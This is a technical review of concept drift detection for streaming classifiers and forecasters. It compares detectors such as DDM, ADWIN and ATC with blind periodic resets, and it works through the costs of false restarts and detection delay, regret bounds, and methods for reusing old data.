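*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, February 2026) tested whether drift detectors make classifiers more accurate, using eleven streams of between 1,600 and 581,012 items. Each classifier predicted an item's class, then received the label and learned from it, a procedure called test-then-train. After an alarm, the classifier started again from scratch. The detectors and classifiers kept their default settings.

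For comparison, they reset the same classifiers at fixed intervals without looking for changes. The interval was 60 items on eight streams and a month or a season of data on the other three. They also included a rule that repeats the last label. The table shows accuracy on five of the streams for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the inputs as independent within each class.

| Method | Electricity | Forest cover | Insects, abrupt | Insects, incremental | Rialto |
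|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, never reset | 76.3% | 56.6% | 53.6% | 46.5% | 18.8% |
| With DDM | 82.4% | 79.3% | 61.2% | 52.5% | 25.0% |
| With ADWIN | 82.3% | 71.4% | 63.2% | 52.6% | 30.3% |
| Reset every 60 items | 86.3% | 81.5% | 54.2% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Repeat the last label | 84.8% | 91.4% | 25.0% | 15.9% | 0.0% |

With naive Bayes, blind resets were more accurate than DDM on nine of the eleven streams and than ADWIN on eight. The two Insects streams were the clear exceptions. They have six classes, so 60 items contain only about ten examples of each class, too few to estimate how the 33 inputs are distributed.

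Accuracy exaggerates the advantage of blind resets. On the Ozone stream, always predicting the more common class is right 92.3 percent of the time. Blind resets reach 91.9 percent and ADWIN 85.7 percent, but ADWIN is better at telling the two classes apart. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance agreement a classifier achieves, and it is 0.25 with ADWIN and 0.21 with blind resets. Across all eleven streams, blind resets have a higher kappa than DDM on six and a lower one on five, and the counts against ADWIN are the same. Gower-Winter and colleagues report that using kappa doesn't change their overall message, but it does reduce the clear lead that blind resets have in accuracy to a near tie.

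The result also depends on the classifier. With a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that adds branches as data arrive, DDM beat blind resets on seven of the eleven streams and ADWIN did so on six. On the Luxembourg stream, the tree's accuracy was 90.2 percent with DDM and 64.0 percent when reset every 32 items. By default, the software used in the study adds no branches until a tree has received 200 items, so a tree reset every 32 or 60 items never grows any.

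Two other detectors, D3 and IBDD, monitor only the inputs. D3 trains a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and raises an alarm when that classifier succeeds. With naive Bayes, the better of D3's two versions beat blind resets on seven of the eleven streams.

### Why random alarms help on the Electricity data

The Electricity stream contains 45,312 half-hourly observations of the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia, from May 1996 to December 1998. The task is to predict whether the price is above or below its average over the last 24 hours. That average barely moves in half an hour, so the label often stays the same for many observations in a row. A classifier that restarts every 60 items learns from at most the last 30 hours of data, so it quickly picks up the prevailing label.

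Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, showed how misleading this can be. She considered a classifier that ignores the inputs, raises alarms at random, and predicts the most common label since the last alarm. With no alarms, it always predicts a fall and is right 58 percent of the time. Its accuracy rises as alarms become more frequent, and reaches 85 percent with an alarm after every item, because it then repeats the last label. If the labels were independent, repeating the last one would be right only 51 percent of the time.

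More than 40 experiments had used the data by then. Of the 17 published accuracies that Žliobaitė collected, only six were higher than the accuracy of always predicting the previous label. She recommended that researchers always include this rule as a baseline.

The original test of DDM on these data was also small. Gama and colleagues reported an error rate of 10.4 percent with DDM on the final day, compared with 12.5 percent for a model trained on the last year and 18.7 percent for one trained on all the earlier data. A day has 48 observations, so these rates correspond to five, six and nine errors.

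In *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), Albert Bifet extended the warning to drift detection in general. Rebuilding a classifier after a fixed number of items gave better predictions than any of the detectors he tested.

But repeated labels can't explain every success of blind resets. On the Rialto stream, the same label never occurs twice in a row, yet blind resets beat DDM and ADWIN. Recent items can be more useful than old ones for other reasons, such as slowly changing inputs.

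### Random forests and less frequent updates

Changing the classifier made a larger difference than adding a detector. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested two that learn from each item as it arrives. The Adaptive Random Forest has a detector for each tree and replaces trees that no longer predict well, while the Aggregated Mondrian Forest has no detectors. The researchers also retrained ordinary random forests at fixed intervals, either on the latest block of data or on all the data so far. The interval was 50 items on most streams, 500 on the Insects streams and 5,000 on the forest-cover data.

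Over the eleven streams, the Adaptive Random Forest had a median rank of 2 among all the methods. The Mondrian forest and the forest retrained on all data each had a median rank of 3, and the forest retrained on recent data had a median rank of 4. No combination of a detector with naive Bayes or a Hoeffding tree had a median rank better than 9.

The retrained forests were at a disadvantage because they learned nothing between updates. In a second experiment, the two online forests followed the same update schedule.

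| Forest | Electricity | Insects, abrupt | Rialto | Yoga |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, updated after every item | 88.3% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 68.8% |
| Adaptive, updated less often | 81.1% | 66.7% | 63.3% | 67.8% |
| Mondrian, updated after every item | 85.0% | 67.2% | 82.8% | 75.5% |
| Mondrian, updated less often | 76.9% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| Retrained on recent data | 81.9% | 69.8% | 80.3% | 62.9% |
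| Retrained on all data | 78.2% | 63.2% | 81.3% | 79.0% |

With equally frequent updates, a retrained forest came first on all eleven streams. The forest retrained on all data won on eight, and the one retrained on recent data won on Electricity and both Insects streams, where including old data apparently hurt performance. An engineer would have to know in advance which of the two to use. The forest retrained on all data beat the Adaptive Random Forest on eight streams, and the one retrained on recent data beat it on seven.

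These results don't isolate the effect of the detectors, because the forests also differ in how they build their trees. A direct test would run the Adaptive Random Forest with its detectors switched off.

### Is drift detection ill-posed?

Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. A detector has to compare stretches of the stream, and the choice of stretches affects what it finds. In their example, the mean of a normal distribution rises in steps over 100 units of time, by about 10 standard deviations in total. If the detector splits this window near the end, the newer part represents the latest distribution well, but the older part mixes many distributions. A split near the start has the opposite effect. Wherever the detector splits the window, the averages of the two parts differ by only about 5 standard deviations.

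They add that nobody can verify most alarms on real data, because the streams rarely come with a record of when they changed. Higher accuracy is often cited as evidence instead, but frequent retraining can raise accuracy even if the alarms are meaningless. An alarm alone also doesn't show what changed or whether it matters. They would prefer methods that show where and how the data changed.

In the example of the rising mean, a detector can misjudge the size and shape of the change, but its alarm is correct because the mean did rise. ADWIN's bound, for instance, applies to every cut it considers, so if the errors are independent, ADWIN is unlikely to cut the window unless the error rate changed somewhere in it.

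Drift detection is impossible if every item may come from a different distribution, because there is then only one observation of each. CUSUM and BOCPD avoid this by assuming that each regime lasts for a while. Detection therefore needs an assumption about how quickly the distribution can change, and that assumption will be wrong for some streams.

Gama and colleagues wrote that they didn't know when drift occurred in the Electricity data, or whether it did. *AIBL* (2026), which tests a new classifier on the same stream, doesn't measure recovery times for this reason. But at least one change is on record. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) notes that neighbouring regions could trade electricity with New South Wales from 2 May 1997, and that three previously constant inputs began to vary that day. This shows that the inputs changed, though not necessarily their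 relation to the price. The Insects streams are a better test, because their creators used temperature to control when the data changed. These are also the streams on which DDM and ADWIN clearly beat blind resets.

In these experiments, DDM and ADWIN at default settings often improve predictions no more than simpler methods do. The accuracy results don't settle whether detection is ill-posed, because if higher accuracy doesn't prove that a detector found real changes, lower accuracy doesn't prove that it missed them.

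Tuning could change the comparison in either direction, since the detectors might do better with other thresholds and the blind resets with other intervals. An interval of 60 items suits the persistent labels of the Electricity data, but a longer one would probably have worked better on the Insects streams.

The experiments also don't account for the work of labelling data or the computation needed for retraining. On Rialto, a stream of 82,250 items, retraining on all the data so far every 50 items means fitting 1,645 forests to a total of about 68 million items. This may be practical for a small random forest but not for a large neural network. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research on data streams mainly aimed at efficient retraining with limited computing power.

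### Why accuracy is a poor measure of detection

In *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, Komorniczak (2026) used artificial streams whose change times she had set. The detector raised alarms at random. After each alarm, a new classifier replaced the old one and stayed fixed until the next alarm. In the main experiment, she compared accuracy with eight measures of detection on 500 streams containing 3 to 25 changes.

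Accuracy was most closely related to the share of missed changes, and was higher when that share was lower. But higher accuracy was also associated with more false alarms and with alarms further from the true changes. A missed change leaves the classifier with an outdated model, whereas a false alarm does little harm if a new model learns quickly. During a gradual change, several alarms in a row can each improve the classifier, even though most of them count as errors when the aim is to report the change once.

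These relationships varied in strength between streams. They were weak for three of the seven programs that generated the data, apparently because the changes had little effect on the classifier's accuracy. The design also favours frequent alarms, since a classifier that doesn't learn between alarms benefits more from a restart than one that learns continuously.

Real detectors show a similar pattern. Tosi and Theobald, in *OPTWIN* (2023), measured delays and false alarms on artificial streams with known changes. They also measured the accuracy of a naive Bayes classifier that restarted after each alarm on the Electricity and forest-cover data. Their own detector, OPTWIN, checks for changes in the average and variability of the errors. The table shows one of its three settings.

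| Detector | Average delay (items) | False alarms per run | Accuracy on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPTWIN | 121 | 0.19 | 84.5% |
| DDM | 569 | 0.73 | 84.6% |
| ADWIN | 132 | 4.4 | 81.3% |
| EDDM | 1,128 | 8.2 | 85.5% |
| STEPD | 197 | 35 | 86.0% |
| ECDD | 132 | 67 | 88.5% |

ECDD raised by far the most false alarms on the artificial streams and had the highest accuracy on the real ones. On the Electricity data it raised 426 alarms, an average of one every 106 items, so it behaved much like a blind reset. Without a detector, accuracy was 66.9 percent.

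The Electricity data are a poor basis for ranking detectors. When Khan and Sadaoui tested eleven detectors on these data with naive Bayes, nine had the same score to two decimal places.

### Rankings when the change times are known

Cerqueira and colleagues combined real data with known change times. They shuffled seven real data sets to remove any existing changes and inserted one change at a random point in each. In one kind of change, for example, they gave every item of one class the label of another. They repeated each experiment 50 times with a Hoeffding tree as the classifier. For each data set, they chose the detector's settings using the other six, to avoid tuning it on the data used to judge it. They counted an alarm as correct if it came during the change or within a set number of items afterwards, between 500 and 2,500 depending on the data set.

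The table shows the average results for gradual label changes. GMA uses a weighted moving average, and SEED is related to ADWIN. STEPD tests whether recent accuracy differs from earlier accuracy.

| Detector | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| SEED | 23% | 59% |
| STEPD | 23% | 54% |
| CUSUM | 8% | 11% |
| GMA | 8% | 100% |
| DDM | 6% | 78% |
| ADWIN | 5% | 27% |
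| Page–Hinkley | 5% | 5% |

GMA detected every change, but about eleven in twelve of its alarms were false. Even for SEED and STEPD, the best detectors overall, about three in four alarms were false. Abrupt changes were generally easier to detect, though not for DDM, which found only 21 percent of the abrupt label changes. Among the detectors with competitive overall scores, ABCD had the fewest false alarms. A version of ABCD that monitors only the inputs was nearly perfect when the inputs abruptly changed places, but it detected none of the label changes.

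CUSUM did poorly here. It is optimal for a shift of known size, but in this benchmark neither error rate is known in advance, and the classifier keeps learning. The lowest Page–Hinkley threshold that Cerqueira and colleagues tried was 30, or roughly 30 more errors than expected. If the tree learns the new labels before making that many extra errors, the detector raises no alarm.

Cerqueira and colleagues suspect that Page–Hinkley has fundamental limitations, because tuning didn't help. But their results on the Electricity data suggest that the classifier also matters. They scored detectors from 0 to 1 with the F1 score, which is high only if most alarms are correct and the detector finds most changes. For label changes, Page–Hinkley scored 0.02 with a Hoeffding tree and 0.78 with OzaBoost, a combination of several classifiers. With OzaBoost, STEPD also scored 0.78 and SEED scored 0.82.

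The rankings also differ between studies. Tosi and Theobald reported an average F1 score of 0.86 for DDM and 0.30 for STEPD. In the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, DDM scored 0.09 and STEPD 0.33 on abrupt label changes. Tosi and Theobald used default settings on artificial streams, while Cerqueira and colleagues inserted changes into real data and tuned the detectors, and they attribute much of STEPD's success to the tuning.

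The benchmark's shuffling removes the daily cycles and runs of identical labels that cause many false alarms in practice. It also removes the advantage that blind resets get from such runs. The benchmark supplies every label immediately, so detection delays would be longer for most deployed models.

Avoiding false alarms matters most when retraining takes a lot of computation. Tosi and Theobald showed this by training a neural network to classify images in a stream where they swapped the labels of two classes at four points. ADWIN raised 15 alarms, 11 of them false, and the network retrained for 61,562 steps. OPTWIN raised five alarms, one of them false, and the network retrained for 23,430 steps. The run took 781 seconds with OPTWIN and 945 with ADWIN.

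## Restarting a forecaster of server load: the price of a false restart and of delay

A false restart requires unnecessary retraining and also makes the predictions worse. Late detection makes them worse too, so squared prediction error can be used to compare the two mistakes.

### What a false restart is worth in hours of delay

The simplest forecaster of server load predicts that the next reading will equal the average of all readings since the last restart. If the readings vary independently around a fixed level with a standard deviation of 1, the average of n readings has an expected squared error of 1/n as an estimate of that level. Noise in the next reading adds the same amount to every forecaster's expected squared error, so we can leave it out when comparing forecasters. The remaining error is the regret, which here is the squared distance between the forecast and the true level,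 summed over time.

Suppose the forecaster holds 1,000 readings and the level stays the same for the next 1,000 hours. Without a restart, the regret over those hours is

1/1,000 + 1/1,001 + … + 1/1,999 ≈ 0.69

After a false restart that keeps only the latest reading, it is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.49

The false restart therefore costs about 6.8, half of it in the first 17 hours.

Now suppose the level does jump by Δ and the detector raises no alarm. The average barely moves at first because the old readings far outnumber the new ones, so each hour of delay adds about Δ² to the total squared error. One false restart adds as much squared error as 6.8/Δ² hours of delay, which is about 7 hours for a jump of one standard deviation and about 27 hours for a jump of half that size.

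If the forecaster holds n readings and the next N hours are quiet, a false restart costs about

0.58 + log( nN / (n + N) )

| Readings held | Quiet hours afterwards | Cost of a false restart | Equal delay, Δ = 1 | Equal delay, Δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4.5 | 4.5 hours | 18 hours |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 5.1 hours | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.1 | 5.1 hours | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.8 | 6.8 hours | 27 hours |
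| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.1 | 9.1 hours | 36 hours |

The size of the jump matters much more than the amount of data. A hundred times as much data on both sides only doubles the cost of a false restart, whereas halving the jump quadruples the equivalent delay. (With only 100 readings held, new readings soon pull the average towards the new level, so the 18 hours in the first row should really be 22.)

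The best threshold also depends on how often changes occur. The table below uses the earlier CUSUM detector for a jump of one standard deviation. It assigns a loss of 6.8 to each false restart and 1 to each hour of delay, and leaves out the loss from relearning after a real change, which is nearly the same for every threshold.

| Threshold | Mean time to false alarm | Delay | Cost per change, one every 1,000 hours | Cost per change, one every 10,000 hours |
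|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 938 hours | 10.3 hours | 17.6 | 83 |
| 6 | 2,570 hours | 12.3 hours | 15.0 | 39 |
| 8 | 19,100 hours | 16.3 hours | 16.7 | 20 |

If the level changes every 1,000 hours, a threshold of 6 is the best of the three, even though it causes about two false restarts for every five real changes. If the level changes every 10,000 hours, a threshold of 6 results in twice the loss of a threshold of 8.

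*Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) similarly bounds the total loss for a controller of a system whose behaviour changes abruptly. The bound adds the loss from each step of delay to the loss from the block of exploration that follows each restart.

### Anytime Tracking CUSUM

CUSUM requires knowing the old level and the size of the jump. In *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) present Anytime Tracking CUSUM (ATC), a detector for this same running average that needs only the standard deviation of the noise, σ, or an upper bound on it.

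Every hour, ATC considers all the ways to split the readings since the last restart into an older part with n₀ readings and a newer part with n₁. For each split it computes

D = √( n₀n₁ / (n₀ + n₁) ) × |older average − newer average| / σ

The square root puts all splits on the same scale. If nothing has changed and the noise is normal, each D behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, whether the newer part has two readings or 500. The largest D is the detection statistic. Half its square is the GLR evidence for a change when the old level must also be estimated.

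ATC raises an alarm when the largest D reaches a threshold γ. If the last restart was at reading r and m readings have arrived since then,

γ² = 6 log m + 2 log(1/α_r) + 2.4

The threshold grows with m, because more readings give chance more opportunities to produce a large D. The quantity α_r is the share of an error budget α that ATC allots to a run starting at reading r:

α_r = 6α / (π²r²)

These shares add up to α over all possible values of r. Gafni and colleagues use this to prove that the expected number of false alarms in the whole stream is at most α, however long the stream is. With α = 0.1, ten independent streams would produce at most one false alarm in total on average. ATC doesn't require the length of the stream or the number of changes in advance, which is why its name includes "anytime".

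Suppose α is 0.1, ATC has been running since the first reading, and the level jumps by one standard deviation after 1,000 readings. Ignoring noise, b readings after the jump the best split gives

D² = 1,000b / (1,000 + b)

The threshold at that point is γ² = 6 log(1,000 + b) + 8.0. The two are equal at about b = 52, when both are just under 50. A jump of half a standard deviation takes about 255 hours to detect, and a jump of two standard deviations takes about 13.

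In each case the delay costs about 50, as much as seven false restarts. This delay occurs after every jump of this kind because ATC keeps the expected number of false restarts below 0.1.

### Why a threshold built for guarantees is so cautious

The proof uses a union bound, which means that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For a single split at a single time, the probability that D exceeds γ by chance is at most 2e^(−γ²/2). Testing up to m splits each hour contributes a factor of m. The sum over all future hours must also stay finite, so the proof includes a further factor of m². The product, m³, leads to the term 6 log m, which accounts for 42 of the 50 in the example.

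At that threshold, each split has about a 3 in 100 billion chance of causing a false alarm. The combined risk is smaller than the sum of the separate risks, because neighbouring splits share nearly all their readings and tend to exceed the threshold together. Raising the error budget α from 0.1 to 0.9 reduces the delay only from 52 hours to about 47.

With this budget, ATC also detects changes faster in runs that start early. If its last restart was at reading 10,000 instead of at the beginning, and the same jump comes 1,000 readings later, ATC takes 95 hours to detect it.

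Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2023), in *A note on online change point detection*, prove a lower limit on the delay of any detector whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. If the level jumps by Δ after n readings, the worst-case average delay is at least

σ² log(n/α) / (2Δ²)

In the example this is only 4.6 hours, which may not be achievable, but a factor of eleven leaves plenty of room to lower the threshold. Their own detector also has a growing threshold, and they recommend setting its values by simulation if data from before the change are available.

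Some proofs require a cautious detector because they assume a very large loss when detection fails. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) analyses a learner that repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs change. The paper adds up the losses from exploration, detection delay and ordinary learning when detection works, but uses a crude bound proportional to the length of the stream when it fails. With a bound that large, failures have to be extremely rare, even though a single false restart of the load forecaster adds only about 7 to the loss.

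A detector can be so cautious that its guarantee has no practical value. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) examines MASTER, a reinforcement learning method whose regret grows at the best possible rate, and finds that its detection mechanism is ineffective on streams of up to at least 1.24 billion steps. In practice, MASTER therefore performed no better than restarting at random.

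Gafni and colleagues compared ATC with constant thresholds on streams of 5,000 to 30,000 readings, in which the mean rose from 0 to 0.75 at reading 50. A constant threshold of 4.81 had the lowest regret on short and medium-length streams, probably because ATC usually misses such an early change. According to the formula for D, with only 49 readings before the change, D levels off at about 5.2 on average, however long the new regime lasts. That is above 4.81 but below ATC's threshold, which is already 5.7 at the time of the change and keeps rising. On longer streams, false alarms accumulated under the constant threshold until its regret exceeded ATC's. Engineers who plan to replace a forecaster after a few months may therefore do better with a constant threshold tuned to that period.

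### How a missed change hides the next one

If a stream has only one change, a detector that misses it at first gets more evidence with every new reading, but if there are several, the next may come before the detector has enough evidence of the previous one. Yu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every regime is long enough, and every jump large enough, for the detector to find each change before the next. ATC's guarantees don't require this assumption, so they have to cover what happens after the detector misses a change.

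Suppose a detector uses the statistic D with a constant threshold of 5 and σ = 1. The load is at level 0 for 100 hours. An upgrade then raises it to 0.65 for another 100 hours, until the engineers withdraw the upgrade and the level returns to 0. Without noise, D reaches √50 × 0.65 ≈ 4.6 by the end of those second 100 hours, so the detector misses the upgrade.

After the withdrawal, the older part of the best split contains 100 readings at 0 and 100 at 0.65. Their average is 0.325, so a drop of 0.65 looks like a drop of only 0.325. D never exceeds √200 × 0.325 = 4.6, however long the third regime lasts, so the detector misses this change too. If it had restarted when the upgrade was installed, it would have compared the new readings with an average of 0.65 and raised an alarm after about 145 hours.

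Gafni and colleagues call this "endogenous confounding" because changes the detector missed contaminate the reference. They prove that under ATC the resulting loss of evidence grows at most logarithmically with the time since the last restart. Only a missed change that produced strong evidence could contaminate the reference heavily, and ATC would probably have detected such a change.

The forecaster also loses little from the changes it misses. With n old readings and b new ones, a jump of Δ leaves the running average wrong by Δn/(n + b). Squaring this error and adding it up over the first b hours gives roughly

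Δ² × nb / (n + b)

which is σ²D² for a split at the change. The evidence for a change is thus nearly the same quantity as the loss the change has caused so far. As long as D stays below γ, the loss stays below about σ²γ². This also holds after a missed change, because the forecast and the test use the same contaminated average. In the example, the return to level 0 costs the forecaster at most about 21. Engineers who want to know which software version caused a problem still lose the date of the change.

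### Changes that aren't worth a restart

Even a perfect detector shouldn't restart the forecaster after every change. Suppose there are 1,000 readings before a jump of Δ standard deviations and 1,000 after it. Ignoring the jump adds a loss of about 500Δ², while restarting at the right moment adds 6.8. Restarting is therefore worthwhile only if the jump exceeds 0.12 standard deviations.

A forecaster also loses little by ignoring a brief change. If the level rises by one standard deviation for five hours and then returns, a forecaster with 1,000 readings loses about 5 by not restarting. It would lose about 9 by restarting at the exact start and end of the episode, mostly because it would have to relearn the old level.

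Economists have studied the same trade-off for single forecasts. Suppose there are n readings from before a break and b from after it. The average of the new readings has no bias, but its variance is σ²/b. The average of all the readings has a smaller variance and a bias of Δn/(n + b). The two are equally accurate for forecasting the next reading when

nb / (n + b) × Δ²/σ² = 1

or in other words, when D would be 1 without noise. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, derive this condition for regression in general and extend it to breaks at unknown dates. An analyst who has to estimate the date will sometimes keep the wrong data, so the break-even value is higher. It falls from 3.0 for a break early in the sample to 1.2 for a break near the end.

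Boot and Pick test whether a break matters for the forecast, rather than whether it exists. In a large collection of macroeconomic and financial series, their test found a third to a half as many breaks as a standard test. Modelling only those breaks gave a substantially lower average squared forecast error than modelling every break the standard test found.

Their test still requires more evidence than the break-even values do, so that it rarely rejects the full sample by mistake. With a 5 percent error rate, its threshold on the scale of D is between 3.4 and 4.9. ATC's threshold of 7 in the example is higher partly because ATC tests every hour, while their test is run once on a finished sample.

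### Bounds on the regret

A real change causes two losses. Relearning the level over N readings costs about log N, and the delay costs about γ², which also grows with the logarithm of time. For a stream of T readings with S changes, Gafni and colleagues prove that ATC's expected regret is at most of order

σ²(S + 1) log T + M²S

where M is the largest distance between any two levels. The second term covers the first forecast after each change, which nobody could have adjusted in time. The bound requires no minimum size for the jumps and no minimum distance between them.

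They also prove that any forecaster, in the worst case, has a regret of at least order

σ²(S + 1) log( T / (S + 1) )

In the argument, a change of size Δ occurs in one of many short windows. A forecaster that adapts quickly in whichever window contains the change must also react often to noise. If it rarely reacts to noise, it needs about σ² log T / Δ² readings to adapt and loses about Δ² on each, so its total loss is about σ² log T per change, regardless of Δ.

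The two bounds differ by a term of order log S for each change. For T = 10,000 and five changes, log T is 9.2 and log(T/(S + 1)) is 7.4, so the gap is small. With 99 changes, the second logarithm falls to 4.6, half the first. Gafni and colleagues conjecture that a forecaster could close the gap if it were given T and S in advance, for example by restarting at least every T/(S + 1) readings, much like a blind reset. It remains open whether a forecaster could do this without that information. Both bounds omit constants, so they describe how the regret grows but don't give its size.

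If changes are frequent enough, regret grows in proportion to the length of the stream, and the forecaster never catches up. In simulations of up to 25,000 readings, regret grew nearly in proportion to stream length when regimes in the longest streams lasted about ten readings. When they lasted about 17, regret still grew more slowly than the stream.

### Five simulated changes and an Amazon server cluster

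In their main simulation, Gafni and colleagues used six regimes with levels 0, 2, 0.5, 2.5, −1.5 and 1.5, and noise with standard deviation 1. The third regime lasted only ten readings. They varied the length of the stream from 600 to 9,000 readings, with 5,000 runs for each length. The average regret grew linearly with the logarithm of the length, as the theorem predicts. For a faster version of ATC that tests only some of the splits, regret grew at the same rate and differed by a constant.

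In a single run of 1,200 readings, ATC missed the start and the end of the brief third regime. Its reference for the fourth regime then combined about 230 readings at level 2 with ten at 0.5, which averaged about 1.94. The jump from 0.5 to 2.5 therefore looked like one of only 0.56. ATC still detected the next change, from 2.5 to −1.5.

ATC also had a lower average regret in this environment than two forecasters without a detector. One averages the last 30 readings, and the other uses a discounted mean, in which every reading loses 2 percent of its weight at each step. The earlier cost comparison shows when to expect this result. The table gives the approximate cost of one change followed by 1,000 readings in the new regime, with ATC in its first run and α = 0.1.

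| Forecaster | Jump of 1 | Jump of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 57 | 61 |
| Average of the last 30 readings | 44 | 128 |
| Discounted mean | 35 | 237 |

The forecasters without a detector do better than ATC after a jump of one standard deviation, because ATC takes so long to detect it. ATC becomes better at around 1.5 standard deviations, and all the jumps in the simulation were at least that large.

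Automatically discarding old data has a similar effect to a restart. *SynForecast* (2026) inserted a single large level shift into simulated monthly series. A neural network that uses only the last 18 observations was almost unaffected by shifts before that window but strongly affected by shifts inside it.

Gafni and colleagues tested three forecasters on real data, a record of average processor use across a cluster of Amazon servers. Operators add machines when use stays high and release them when it is low, so errors in tracking the level can be expensive. ATC had the lowest cumulative regret. The other two adapted more slowly and had large spikes in regret after changes, especially after a big jump near the end.

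The jumps in this record are large compared with its noise. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) estimates the three main levels at about 3, 34 and 99 percent, with noise of about 2 percentage points. ATC can detect a jump Δ of 30 points or more from a single reading, so it loses about Δ² once. A window of 30 readings loses about 10.5Δ², and the discounted mean about 25Δ². A record with smaller jumps would be a harder test for ATC.

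The comparison also depends on how the researchers defined the server's true level, which is unknown. They marked four change points by hand and took the average between them as the truth, which suits a method that assumes constant levels with abrupt jumps. They tuned the window and the discount on other data, but they used a single series for the comparison and compared ATC only with these two forecasters, not with another change detector.

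ATC also depends on a good value for σ. On the Amazon data, Gafni and colleagues got the best results with σ = 1, which they had estimated offline from the data. With σ = 4, ATC still tracked the level reliably. With σ = 0.5, it raised so many false alarms that the regret kept climbing. Halving σ doubles every D, which has the same effect as halving the threshold.

Overestimating σ is harmless only when the jumps are large. In the example with 1,000 readings and a jump of one standard deviation, setting σ four times too high would keep D below the threshold forever. Correlated readings make long averages more variable, so a σ estimated from single readings would be too low.

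### Keeping the readings since the change

ATC's restart wastes data even when the alarm is correct. In the one-standard-deviation example, about 52 readings from the new regime have arrived by the time of the alarm, and ATC discards all but the latest. Relearning the level from that one reading costs about 7.4 over the rest of the 1,000 hours, compared with about 3 if ATC started with all 52.

At a conference in April 2026, Grava and Vrins, in *Optimal Training of the Online Newton Algorithm based on Conformal CUSUM*, presented a method that keeps these readings. Their forecaster is a linear regression that updates its coefficients after every observation. The detector is a conformal martingale, the imaginary gambler who bets on the ranks of the forecast errors, with a change that makes it work like CUSUM. Instead of the gambler's total wealth, it monitors

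the largest value of (wealth now) / (wealth just before observation j)

over all past observations j. Losses from a long stable regime therefore can't delay the alarm. When the ratio reaches the threshold, the j with the largest ratio gives an estimate of when the change took place. The method, called Lean-ONS, then refits the regression on the data since that date and continues from there.

Grava and Vrins simulated 2,000 observations with five inputs and changed all five coefficients after the first 1,000. The table gives averages over 500 runs. The oracle is the same regression, restarted from scratch at the true time of the change.

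| Method | Total squared error | Mean squared error after the change | Mean squared error in the first 100 observations after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1,038 | 0.62 | 3.85 |
| Lean-ONS | 1,623 | 1.20 | 9.67 |
| Passive–aggressive regression | 2,273 | 1.47 | 9.25 |
| Restart after an ADWIN alarm | 8,219 | 7.79 | 75.59 |
| No restart | 74,652 | 74.23 | 134.66 |

Lean-ONS was the best method apart from the oracle. Passive–aggressive regression, which strongly corrects its coefficients after every large error, recovered slightly faster at first but was less accurate later.

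About 500 of each total is noise that no forecaster could predict, so Lean-ONS had roughly twice the oracle's avoidable error. Most of the difference probably comes from detection delay. The old coefficients cause an average squared error of about 148 per observation after the change, so the extra 585 corresponds to about four observations of delay.

The experiment doesn't show how much Lean-ONS gains from keeping the recent data, because the ADWIN version differs in both its detector and its restart. Grava and Vrins also tuned every method on simulated streams with the same change. They point out that the usual guarantee on false alarms doesn't strictly apply, because the regression keeps learning and its errors change even in a stable regime. They suggest, as one remedy, comparing new errors with a fixed set of earlier ones.

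### Blending old and new data

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that including some readings from before a break can reduce the squared forecast error, even when the date of the break is known. The best share of old data is larger if the break is small, if few new readings are available, or if the noise increased at the break. In these cases, old data add little bias and remove a lot of variance.

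*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 250 readings before a break and 250 after it. A forecaster can average either the last 250 or all 500. Using all 500 increases the mean squared error on the newer readings by a quarter of the squared difference between the two halves' averages. The method discards the older half only if this increase exceeds a threshold.

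A forecaster can also combine both averages. If the date of the break is known, the best weight for the average of all the data is

1 / (1 + D²)

where D is again the value without noise, and the average of the new data gets the rest. At D = 1 each gets half, and at D = 2 the average of all the data gets 20 percent. Boot and Pick find that if the date has to be estimated, this blend is less accurate than using all the data when the break is small. Over a wide range of break sizes and dates, however, it is more accurate than using only the new data. BOCPD handles uncertainty about the date by averaging its forecasts over all run lengths.

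### Reusing data when a regime returns

After a recurring change, such as the withdrawal of an upgrade, the forecaster could reuse data from the earlier regime instead of relearning its level. In *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, Gafni and colleagues calculate how much this can reduce error, which they measure as absolute instead of squared error. They consider a level that changes S times over T readings but takes only K different values. Relearning the level after every change adds error on the order of σ√(ST), even if the forecaster is told when the changes happen. If it is also told which regime has returned and pools all the data from that regime, the added error falls to the order of σ√(KT). With 10,000 readings, 100 changes and four levels, these expressions give 1,000σ and 200σ.

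Their method, Exposure-Capped Reuse (ECR), gets neither piece of information. It divides the stream into blocks with ATC's detector and stores each block at the next alarm. Every hour, it compares the current block's average with that of each stored block. If the difference is small enough to be noise, it includes the stored block's readings in its forecast. ECR uses odd-numbered readings for these decisions and even-numbered ones for the forecasts, so noise in the readings it averages for a forecast can't influence which blocks it selects.

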